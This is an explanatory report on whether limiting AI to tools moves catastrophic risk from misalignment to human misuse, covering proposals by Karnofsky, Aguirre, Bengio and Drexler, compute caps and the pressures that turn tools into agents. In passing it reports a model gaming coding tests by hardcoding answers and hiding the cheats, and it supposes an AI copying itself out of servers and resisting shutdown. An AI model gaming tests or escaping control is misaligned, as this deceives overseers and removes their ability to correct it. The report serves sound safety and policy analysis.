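# Does limiting AI to tools shift catastrophic risk from misalignment to human misuse?

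## What it means to limit AI to tools

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that people keep under their direction by limiting its actions, goals, range of tasks or overall capability. Researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have proposed such limits in several forms since the early 2010s. An AI with no aims of its own, or no means of acting on them, cannot pursue them against people. Critics mostly raise two objections. Some say that the danger then passes to whoever controls the AI, since a system that never refuses orders will carry out terrible ones too. Others doubt that the limits would last, because firms and armies that let their AI act alone would outpace those that don't.

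If limits on AI only move the danger from machines to people, governments that adopt them will gain less than they hoped and will also need strong checks on the people who use AI. The limits are worth much more if they also make AI less useful to a would-be tyrant or terrorist.

An *agent* is an AI that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps, with little human approval along the way. *Misalignment* means that an AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Misuse* means that people deliberately use an AI to do serious harm, including to seize power, and the AI works as they intend. *Structural risk* is harm that comes from competition and incentives, without any malfunction or anyone intending the harm.

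This definition of misuse is wider than the one in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which counts only what a user does against the developer's intent. The narrower definition makes sense for a company guarding its product against outsiders. But it leaves out developers who use the AI against everyone else and governments that pressure developers to do so, and those cases matter a lot here.

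### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the best-known version of the idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute was a charity that expected advanced AI to maximise some goal, and wanted to make sure the goal was a good one. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the goal. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer option, which was to limit AI to tools.

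Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described such a program as working in two steps. It first calculates which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what *A* is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions also score well. An agent does the same calculation but then executes *A*. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose to have the program display the result instead of acting on it. Such a program does not optimise for what the user does next, so there is no reason to expect it to deceive the user.

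Karnofsky anticipated the obvious objections. He argued that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and yield another tool. If it needed more data, it could display a recommendation to collect some. Some people might still build agents to gain power before their rivals did, but Karnofsky replied that they would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security to stop them. He thus saw people as a source of risk from the start, though he was thinking of those who launch agents, not those who misuse tools.

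Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied the same year that tool AI was not obviously the best idea, though he did not call it a bad one. He said that building it safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

Yudkowsky saw a problem with the word "display". A route is easy to read, but the reason the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a search tree with billions of branches. If a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have to take the explanation on faith. If the designers then require that people understand the plan, the program selects its outputs partly by their effect on a human mind. Yudkowsky borrowed an illustration from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is near and certain, and the patient despairs and dies, which makes the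 report true at no cost. The program was not malicious, but displaying an answer is itself an action, and the program's search found an answer that was effective because of how the patient reacted to it.

He also doubted that step one would stay simple. Researchers needed about thirty years, and a good deal of new mathematics and code, to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A program that beats humanity at such problems would have to do that kind of research itself, so a lot would happen before it displayed an answer. In an older remark, which Katja Grace quotes in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, Yudkowsky went further and said that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think.

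How much this weakens the proposal seems to depend on whether people can check the output without relying on the program's explanation. A driver finds out within the hour whether the route was good. A laboratory can test whether a protein works, but may learn only much later what else it does.

Karnofsky himself later saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he did not give up on it altogether. He announced a change of mind about AI risk in September 2016, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and gave his reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He thought reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward, might produce an effective agent much more easily than an effective tool. Deep learning also made it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers, which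 he had counted on being able to do.

Yudkowsky now bases his view, which his co-author Nate Soares shares, more on how companies make AI than on the logic of planning. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AIs rather than craft them, so they cannot make an AI docile just by wanting it to be. They cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. Without being asked to, it sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and users reported that it hid the cheats in other files. They expect more training on hard tasks to make AIs more driven and more like agents.

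Claude was already doing multi-step coding work in these cases, so they are not evidence that an AI that only gives advice would misbehave. They do undermine an assumption that was natural in 2012, that programmers write step two and can therefore pick which version they get. Today's developers have the cruder choice of whether to connect the system's output to anything.

### Five things people call a tool

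The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AIs into four types in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Grace's guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A *sovereign* acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. A *tool* is software that does not behave like an agent pursuing a goal. Bostrom thought that each type could more or less emulate the others, so that they do not differ in ultimate capability. (An oracle that supplies perfect blueprints, plus somebody willing to follow them, comes to much the same thing as a genie.)

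Bostrom also saw the misuse problem. In a passage that Gwern Branwen quotes in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he warns that an oracle working exactly as intended would still be "a source of immense power", perhaps enough to give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else. He suggested an oracle that refuses questions whose answers it predicts would be catastrophic. Such refusals would guard against misuse by the operator, but an oracle could work perfectly well without them.

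Later writers have used "tool" in more ways than Bostrom did. In *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre reserves the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and calls AI that doesn't combine all three a tool. The table lists five meanings of "tool".

| What people call a tool | What the limit restricts | Example | What a malicious operator still gets |
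|---|---|---|---|
| AI that only advises | Actions | Google Maps, as Karnofsky described it | The best advice the system can give |
| AI with no goals of its own | Goals | Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict | Answers that serve the operator's goals |
| AI confined to bounded tasks | Scope | Eric Drexler's model of many separate AI services | Whatever harm fits inside the task, or inside several tasks combined |
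| AI that lacks Aguirre's three-way combination | High autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once | AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | Up to two of the three at a high level |
| AI that simply obeys | Neither capability nor autonomy | An AGI that follows every order | Everything the AI can do |

Real proposals often combine these limits. Karnofsky, for example, wanted an AI that only advises and has no goals. But an AI can have one limit without the other. An oracle might have goals but be able to act only by answering questions, while Grace imagines a program that reads scientific papers and writes popular books all day, unsupervised, without pursuing any particular goal. None of these limits guarantees safety. Aguirre likens tool AI to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, but chainsaws still injure people.

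Unlike the other kinds of tool AI, an AI that simply obeys is still an agent. In Karnofsky's scheme, an agent calculates which action *A* would maximize a parameter *P* and then executes *A*. Obedience determines only who chooses *P*. Bostrom would call such a system a genie. Suppose an operator orders it to bring a country's newspapers under one owner and then leaves it alone for six months. It plans, negotiates, buys and threatens, and reports back when it has finished. It has obeyed the whole time while acting as an agent with all its capabilities intact.

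*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), by the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, distinguishes dynamic from static alignment. An AI is *dynamically* aligned with someone if its goals keep matching that person's goals even as the person changes their mind. It is only *statically* aligned if the goals match now but may diverge later. Dynamic alignment protects better against an AI pursuing its own goals, but it also permits longer and more sophisticated misuse, because the operator can rely on the AI at every stage of a plan. The paper argues that corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of outside correction, involves a similar tradeoff, because whoever can correct such an AI can also repurpose it.

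### What it would mean for the risk to shift

Suppose a limit works and the risk from misalignment falls. The risk from misuse may rise as a result, which this report calls *transfer*. It may instead stay the same (*residue*) or fall as well (*joint reduction*). People who say that tool AI "shifts" the risk to humans could mean transfer or residue, but only transfer increases the risk from misuse.

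Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that lowering an AI's agency reduces the risk from misalignment but raises the risk from misuse. They reason that a superhuman AI that coherently pursued a set of goals, including resisting misuse, would probably succeed most of the time, and that removing its agency would remove that obstacle. The argument is valid, but it requires an AI that has good goals and keeps them. If developers cannot yet build one, limiting agency does not remove any such protection. Their more general argument for a tradeoff does not have this weakness, because it depends only on control. Nobody can carry out a long plan for dictatorship with an AI that won't stick to the plan, so methods that make AI controllable make such plans possible.

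A limit on AI leaves a misuse risk in place when it removes something the misuser didn't need. For example, a chemist who wants a recipe for a poison needs only advice, so an AI that can only advise is just as useful to them.

To reduce both risks, limiting AI to tools has to address misuse as well as misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that for systems short of AGI, agency makes misuse worse, because an agent can work on a dangerous objective by itself. Without such an agent, the attacker has to supply the labour and perhaps the skill. They also list "uniform improvements", measures that plausibly lower at least one of the two risks without raising the other. Most of these are social, such as slowing races between developers or having outsiders assess a system before its release.

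The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without any limit there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment and a 5% chance of one from misuse, and that the two never happen together. Suppose also that limiting AI to tools cuts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe to 2%.

| Invented case | Misalignment | Misuse | Total | Misuse as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
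| No limit | 10% | 5% | 15% | 33% |
| Limit, with transfer | 2% | 9% | 11% | 82% |
| Limit, with residue | 2% | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Limit, with joint reduction | 2% | 3% | 5% | 60% |

Misuse makes up a larger share of total risk in every case with a limit, even the one where misuse becomes less likely. So even if most of the remaining risk comes from misuse, that is not evidence of transfer. Transfer also would not by itself make the limit a mistake, because the limit removes 8 percentage points of misalignment risk. Total risk increases only if misuse risk rises by more than 8 points, to above 13%.

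The arithmetic simplifies by assuming that misalignment and misuse are separate and together account for all the risk. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap and leave some risks out. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of a company's servers, which would involve both misalignment and misuse.

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, a category that includes misalignment. They argue that both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that went wrong. Often the causes go further back. On one reading of the First World War, which historians still dispute, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the railways worked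 as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk structural if the danger would not have been much smaller had a single person or machine behaved differently. A similar three-way division is now common. For example, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its summary of the *International AI safety report 2026*, groups the sources of harm into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

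The other example is closer to tool AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Someone in the same position could make an AI that only advises act on its own advice with an equally small change, from "display *A*" to "execute *A*".

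## The proposal to ban AGI and build tools instead

A developer can turn an adviser into an agent with one small change, so a limit that only the developer enforces offers little protection. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes that governments enforce the limit. They would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by international agreement. They would also make AGI so legally and financially risky that companies would not build it until they could show that it is safe. Companies could still build everything else.

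Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little under this proposal. The world already has biologists and physicists, and they need better instruments more than artificial colleagues. Those instruments can be small. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's general model from 2023. People can still build AGI later if it turns out to offer something that tools can't, but they can't undo a catastrophe. He admits that some cures will come later as a result, which is a serious loss for anyone who is ill now.

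Aguirre's test for AGI measures autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is high if a system can carry out complex tasks of many steps without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Generality is high if the system can handle tasks that nobody trained it for, and intelligence is high if it matches human experts. Aguirre rates AlphaFold high only in intelligence and GPT-4 high only in generality. An oracle that answered expert questions on any subject would be high in both intelligence and generality but would still be a tool.

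If an AI lacks any of the three properties, people still have to do part of the work. The oracle could plan a fraud, but a person would have to commit it. People have all three properties, so an AI that also had all three could replace them completely.

The line between tools and AGI is hard to maintain, though. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two, and that a very capable and general system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan badly, or oracles that avoid answering questions about what to do. In early 2025 he already rated OpenAI's o3 as highly intelligent, so only a lack of autonomy kept a general model like it out of the AGI category. The "could easily make it do so" standard is demanding here, because a chatbot needs only a short program around it to start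 acting.

### Why AGI would absorb power

Companies and governments want AGI largely because they expect it to give them power, but Aguirre thinks it would absorb power instead. In the essay's chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he starts from the fact that nobody knows how to make such a system fully obedient or make it care about people. Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Corporations that want only profit seek political influence for much the same reason.

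He then supposes that someone does solve obedience. The person in charge would be like the chief executive of a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster. If the executive spent one working day on a decision, the staff would feel they had waited five months. The executive could either hold everything up or approve things without understanding them, and a rival who approved faster would win. Before long, the executive would just be approving whatever the staff proposed.

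Obedient AGI would also frighten other countries. The first government to build it would have to stop its rivals from building it too, and the rivals would know this. They would expect to lose their own power whether or not they thought the AGI was under control, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Aguirre expects sabotage at first and possibly a catastrophic war.

Aguirre's later essay *Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful control of an AI system as requiring that people can understand it, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that people would lose any contest over these powers with a faster and more strategic AI, and that even a well-aligned superintelligence would be too fast and complex for them to direct. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes his summary that advanced AI "will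 less and less bestow power — as a tool does".

This argument is much more convincing for superintelligence than for AI at about human level. Aguirre allows that human-level AI might be manageable, since clever and wilful people more or less are. So AGI could grant power to whoever commands it for some years, and he expects that companies or governments in control of it would concentrate power in themselves. Even if a dictator's AI eventually took over, the dictator could still harm people before then.

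But those years seem to strengthen the case for a ban. A ban would keep obedient AGI from a would-be dictator and protect everyone from a disobedient one, so it could reduce both misuse and misalignment, but only if it also binds governments. That is the best reason to think that Aguirre's version of tool AI does more than shift risk from misalignment to misuse.

### How governments would enforce it

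Aguirre proposes four measures. Under *compute accounting*, developers would report the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used for any model that takes more than 10^25 to train or runs at more than 10^18 per second. *Hard caps* would forbid anything above 10^27 operations in total or 10^20 per second. He equates the per-second cap with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

*Strict liability* would make developers of AGI pay for any harm it did, without the victim having to prove fault. All the companies involved would share the liability, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers could claim a safe harbour, with only ordinary fault-based liability, if their system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable, or if its computation fell below a threshold set at least ten times lower than the caps. Aguirre likes liability partly because legislators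 could clarify it quickly, without waiting for detailed technical standards.

The fourth measure is *tiered regulation*. In the table, a safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
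| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guarantees of control, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Anything above either cap | Ban, until countries agree to raise the cap | The same |

So the plan does not strictly ban AGI below the caps. A developer who could give the guarantees in tier 3 could build it, but Aguirre thinks nobody can give them at present.

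The plan relies on controlling chips because they are much harder to copy than software. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Each chip could require regular permission from a remote "governor" and stop working without it. The governor could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signed message. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast enough reply proves that the chip is nearby.

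Such rules would likely be hard to pass. Aguirre complains that most AI companies opposed even SB 1047, a California safety bill that he considers quite mild. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed a narrower law. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the narrower law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI.

### The caps and the Claude figures

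Aguirre set the training cap above every model that existed in March 2025. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The cap would therefore have allowed these models, which used less than a tenth of the compute it permitted.

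The safe harbour is a worse problem. Its thresholds for "small" systems would be at least ten times below the caps, which puts the training threshold at 10^26 or less. If regulators had set it at 10^26, most of the year's Claude models would have qualified on training. Any that also ran slowly enough would have escaped strict liability, however autonomous, general and intelligent they were.

Some of them might not pass under Aguirre's own method of counting, which includes every computation that feeds into a model. If a model learns from a larger model's output, the larger model's total counts toward its own. Anthropic may not count that way. "Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, uses a figure of 3×10^26 for one of Anthropic's largest models and guesses about 1.5×10^27 for a successor due to start training in January 2027. These are an outsider's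 estimates, but if they are right, the cap will start to restrict new models next year. By then, the models just under the cap will be far more capable than any Aguirre was looking at when he chose it.

He foresaw this difficulty. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and says that a cap wouldn't be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved that fast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A task that needs 10^27 operations would need only 10^26 after two and a half years at the 2.5-fold rate, or after about 15 months at the sixfold rate. At the sixfold rate, the training cap would have had to fall to roughly 4×10^25 operations to allow no more capability in December 2026 than in March 2025.

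Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap, but each reduction would extend controls to smaller chip clusters and more companies, and make a secret project easier to hide. The reporting threshold of 10^25 is easier to defend, because it can apply to a model before anyone has decided how dangerous the model is. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly recommends using computation to select models for testing, and updating the threshold and adding other measures over time.

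Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any further training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their AI well enough. Loss tracks a model's ability more directly than computation does. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss alone would miss much of what makes a model a good agent.

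### Misuse of the permitted tools

In another chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre asks whether people can manage powerful tools and answers with "a clear…maybe". He says tools are "probably manageable" if they stay comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025. The efficiency figures suggest that his caps would not have kept tools at that level.

Aguirre's main example of misuse is a person who wants a new chemical weapon. Today that person needs money and a team of chemists, and has to persuade the team to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. A powerful tool would supply the skill and wouldn't need persuading. He thinks that improved versions of current training methods, which teach models to refuse such requests, may well be enough while the developer controls access. People can remove the refusals from a published model, so he wants strict limits on which models anyone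 may publish, similar to the limits on information about nuclear weapons.

The three-part test doesn't help much here, since a poisoner may need only advice. The ordinary rule would put a narrow, passive expert AI for virology in tier 1. Aguirre notes, though only in a footnote, that such a system should probably go in a higher tier. Protection against weapons of this kind therefore depends mostly on restricting access.

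Against concentrated power he offers a different set of remedies:

- governments or nonprofit organisations could develop AI for the public, under democratic oversight or a charter;
- companies could pay the people whose data they train on, and a public fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend;
- AI assistants could owe their users a fiduciary duty, as a lawyer owes one to a client, and put the user's interests above the provider's.

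The payments would spread the money, but citizens who receive them would still have no say in what the AI does. Public development gives the AI to the state, one of the parties Aguirre worries about, so its value depends on how good the oversight is. The assistants look more promising because they could give ordinary users a check on companies, though he expects them to become less loyal by default. A loyal assistant could also help a user with bad intentions, which is the chemist problem again, and this is presumably why he also wants assistants limited according to risk.

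### Who gets to hold the tools

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, opposes restrictions like these because he fears a world in which a few companies control AI more than one in which everybody has it. He is the best-known defender of *open weights*, the practice of publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. In 2023 he signed Mozilla's joint statement on AI safety and openness, which argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. On this view, if a criminal has a strong model, it matters that the police and the victims have one too.

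Aguirre replies that people can remove safeguards once a model is published, and that open models may not disperse power anyway, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. Linux weakens this comparison, because it is free, runs most of the internet's servers, and limits what any seller can demand. He has the better argument on safeguards, at least for pathogens. A defender with the same AI as a hacker can find a software flaw first and fix it, but a vaccine takes months to make and distribute, and a single attacker is enough to start an outbreak.

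In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policies to stop AI from spreading are hard to enforce, concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build it, and create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient enough to absorb attacks, whoever has the technology.

Aguirre concedes that his scheme looks "a lot like a nationalization of computation" within a country. He considers that much safer than a government merging with the AI companies and taking over the models. The governor could see how much computation a chip was doing without seeing the data or the model, and the chips could require signatures from several governors before they ran.

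Those signatures matter because whoever can switch off everyone else's chips has a power that nobody has now. A president who controlled the only governor could exempt the army and cut off the opposition. Having several governors prevents this only if they don't answer to the same person. In Aguirre's example of how the plan might unfold, the United States acts first, by executive order or through an existing agency, and the international body comes later. Narayanan and Kapoor have most reason to fear that early stage, and as training gets cheaper, the governor would be pushed to reach ever smaller users. The objection doesn't defeat the case for limits, but it is a strong reason to settle who will control the chips before building the means to switch them off.

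### An AI that only estimates

Others have made similar but less elaborate proposals. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 calls for people to stay in charge of AI and opposes concentrated power. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants to build what he calls humanist superintelligence, which would be extremely capable in fields such as medicine but have limited autonomy and always serve people. He would allow much more capable AI than Aguirre would, and he relies on the developer to keep the limits in place.

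In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a *Scientist AI* that explains the world but has no goals of its own. One part would produce theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. If a company's website claimed that a drug was safe, the system would treat the claim as something the company wrote, and separately estimate how likely the drug was to be safe. If several theories fitted the evidence, it would keep all of them and report its uncertainty. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

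A Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for agents. Suppose an agent in a laboratory proposes to order a strand of DNA. If the Scientist AI estimates a 2% chance that the order leads to serious harm, and the laboratory's limit is 0.1%, the system blocks the order. The agent doesn't have to be trustworthy for this check to work, but the estimate has to be good even in new situations. Yudkowsky's doubt that an oracle can do without goals also applies to a Scientist AI used this way.

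The same check could also block a person's request, because it estimates the risk of harm regardless of who is asking. Used this way, a Scientist AI would reduce misuse as well as misalignment. Without the check, a user could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably achieve some goal and carry out each answer, so that the two together would act as an agent. Bengio has long argued that safe designs also need laws and international oversight, because people can still misuse a machine that has no goals of its own. The operator of a guardrail also sets its threshold, so a laboratory in a hurry could raise the limit from 0.1% to 5%, and the order would go through.

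## Whether competition turns tools into agents

Laboratories that loosen their own safety limits usually do so in response to a rival. If AI that acts alone earns more than AI that waits for approval, developers may drop their limits one by one, each for a sensible commercial reason. This is a structural risk because it could happen without anyone wanting the overall result. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that competition pushes developers so strongly toward agents, because he thinks bounded tools could do nearly everything an agent could. Gwern Branwen thinks agents will outcompete tools.

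### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services, which starts from how people develop and use AI. Engineers build systems to perform tasks, such as translating a text or designing a part. AI research also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually take those over too. Eventually one service develops new services, and a customer who wants something new can have a system built for it. Together the services would have the range of a general intelligence, though no single service would need that range.

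In this model, AI speeds up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Agents are one product the services can supply, and progress doesn't depend on them. Drexler also argues that people could stop approving every experiment but still set the research goals and monitor the results. He thought competition gave them little reason to hand over strategic decisions. A trading firm may need software that reacts in microseconds, for example, but its directors can take a week to decide whether to enter a new market.

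In his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of the report, Scott Alexander compared the services to single-purpose machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while people built a car, a crane and a gun. He found most of this convincing but wondered about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, which seem to need general reasoning. He also suspected that the services would be less effective than an agent, so people would eventually feel pressure to build one. Alexander said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

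A reviewer on LessWrong was about 50% confident that the services model, plus ordinary vigilance, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe. The reviewer also suggested that if developers find they have to give their systems broad goals to compete, this would be a warning sign that something is wrong with the model.

The model does much less to address misuse. Drexler acknowledged that AI services could empower bad actors, and Slate Star Codex describes him as more worried about criminals, enemy militaries and addictive products than about rogue services. But he wrote little about the problem and seemed to hope that the usual institutions would cope. Another critic on LessWrong objected that the services would put the world under the control of whoever held the highest permissions. Limiting each service to one task does little to stop someone who can command all of them.

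Drexler returned to the model in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He still thought the model fitted reality quite well, since developers could easily adapt a general system to a narrow role. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He also conceded that people would probably build them, although he knew of no persuasive argument that they were worth more. He expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, malicious or power-hungry people. That alone wouldn't mean that risk had moved from misalignment to misuse, because misuse can become the main threat without becoming more likely.

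### Human approval as a bottleneck

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic argument first. A tool has to wait for a person to approve its advice and act on it. As the AI gets faster, that wait takes up more and more of the total time. Branwen uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about what happens when only part of a process speeds up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

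Here *p* is the fraction of the original time taken by the part that is sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If human approval takes half the time, *p* is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. The table compares that process with one that drops human approval.

| Speed of the AI's part | Whole process with approval | Whole process without approval |
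|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 1× | 2× |
| 10 times faster | 1.8× | 20× |
| 100 times faster | 2× | 200× |

At first, a firm that stops requiring human approval doubles its speed. Once the AI is a hundred times faster, dropping approval makes the firm about a hundred times faster than a rival that keeps it. So the temptation to drop approval grows as AI improves, even if people don't get any worse at checking.

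Branwen adds that people who supervise a program probably do get worse at catching its mistakes. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people picked from moves the program suggested. By around 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of the human, sometimes through just a misclick. Drivers who follow satellite navigation similarly lose the ability to notice a bad route. A person who approves everything slows the system down without making it much safer.

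The argument is strong for high-speed trading, where a slow firm loses the trade. It is much weaker where human approval takes up little of the total time. If a new drug needs ten years of trials and one month of human approval, dropping the approval would save less than 1% of the time. The LessWrong reviewer guessed that human checks would delay an AI working on a cure for cancer by somewhere between hours and months, which most people would accept. Amdahl's law therefore predicts that competition will remove people first from fast, repeated decisions that cost little to make, but not that it will remove them everywhere.

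Branwen also concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters and the danger of one fault affecting every copy at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents. Aguirre's liability rules are an attempt to slow it in this way. But Branwen expects the pressure to adopt agents to remain, because people want results more than advice. For example, investors want to make money, not to receive an excellent stock tip that is good for only a few microseconds.

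### Whether agents also think better

Branwen considers a second argument more important. An AI that can choose what to compute, which data to study and which experiments to run will learn more than one that takes whatever people give it. If that's right, a tool would be worse than an agent even at giving advice.

A program that can choose its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". If it is given randomly chosen examples, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to locate the point to within ε. If it can choose its examples, it can test the midpoint, discard half the line and repeat, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an accuracy of one thousandth, it needs about 10 examples instead of about 1,000.

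Real systems such as AlphaGo show the same effect. AlphaGo became about as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game contained. Branwen also counts smaller choices, such as which part of a picture a network processes in detail or how long it works on a hard question.

But most of these choices take place inside a computer. A program can pick its own practice problems without having access to money. Drexler could accept nearly all of Branwen's examples and still limit the finished system to giving advice, so the argument supports agency during training much better than agency in the world. The finished system may still be unsafe, since this kind of training may produce the driven systems that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

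*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also contains what Branwen calls a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. An agent can always choose to only communicate, in which case it works as a tool.

The proof is valid, but it concerns the best possible agent, which a developer may not get. Branwen's conditions are that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and plans far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. He also admits that agents can need more computation and are harder to build. The proof also covers only performance, and a buyer who cares about safety may pay more for a system that can't send money than for one that can but has learned not to.

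Another reply is that language models learned most of what they know from a fixed body of text, without needing to explore. OpenAI's figures give this some support. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI's measure of prediction error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. As the error fell, the models became capable of fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently solving open problems in mathematics.

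But prediction doesn't seem to explain all of this. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how quickly reasoning models with published weights improve if their skill at prediction stays the same. Their scores on a general index of capability still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So perhaps half of recent progress came from other sources, mainly the training that follows prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Even if it does, the figure doesn't measure how much agency itself contributes, because not all of this later training is practice at acting.

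Training an AI on text also doesn't guarantee that it will be a tool. Branwen took the danger of agents emerging inside tools more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could play the part of an agent. Drexler made much the same observation in 2023.

### Other routes from tool to agent

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that many valuable tasks call for systems that make and carry out plans based on a good understanding of the world. Developers therefore have strong incentives to build such systems, and may also create them by accident if training on complicated tasks produces planning.

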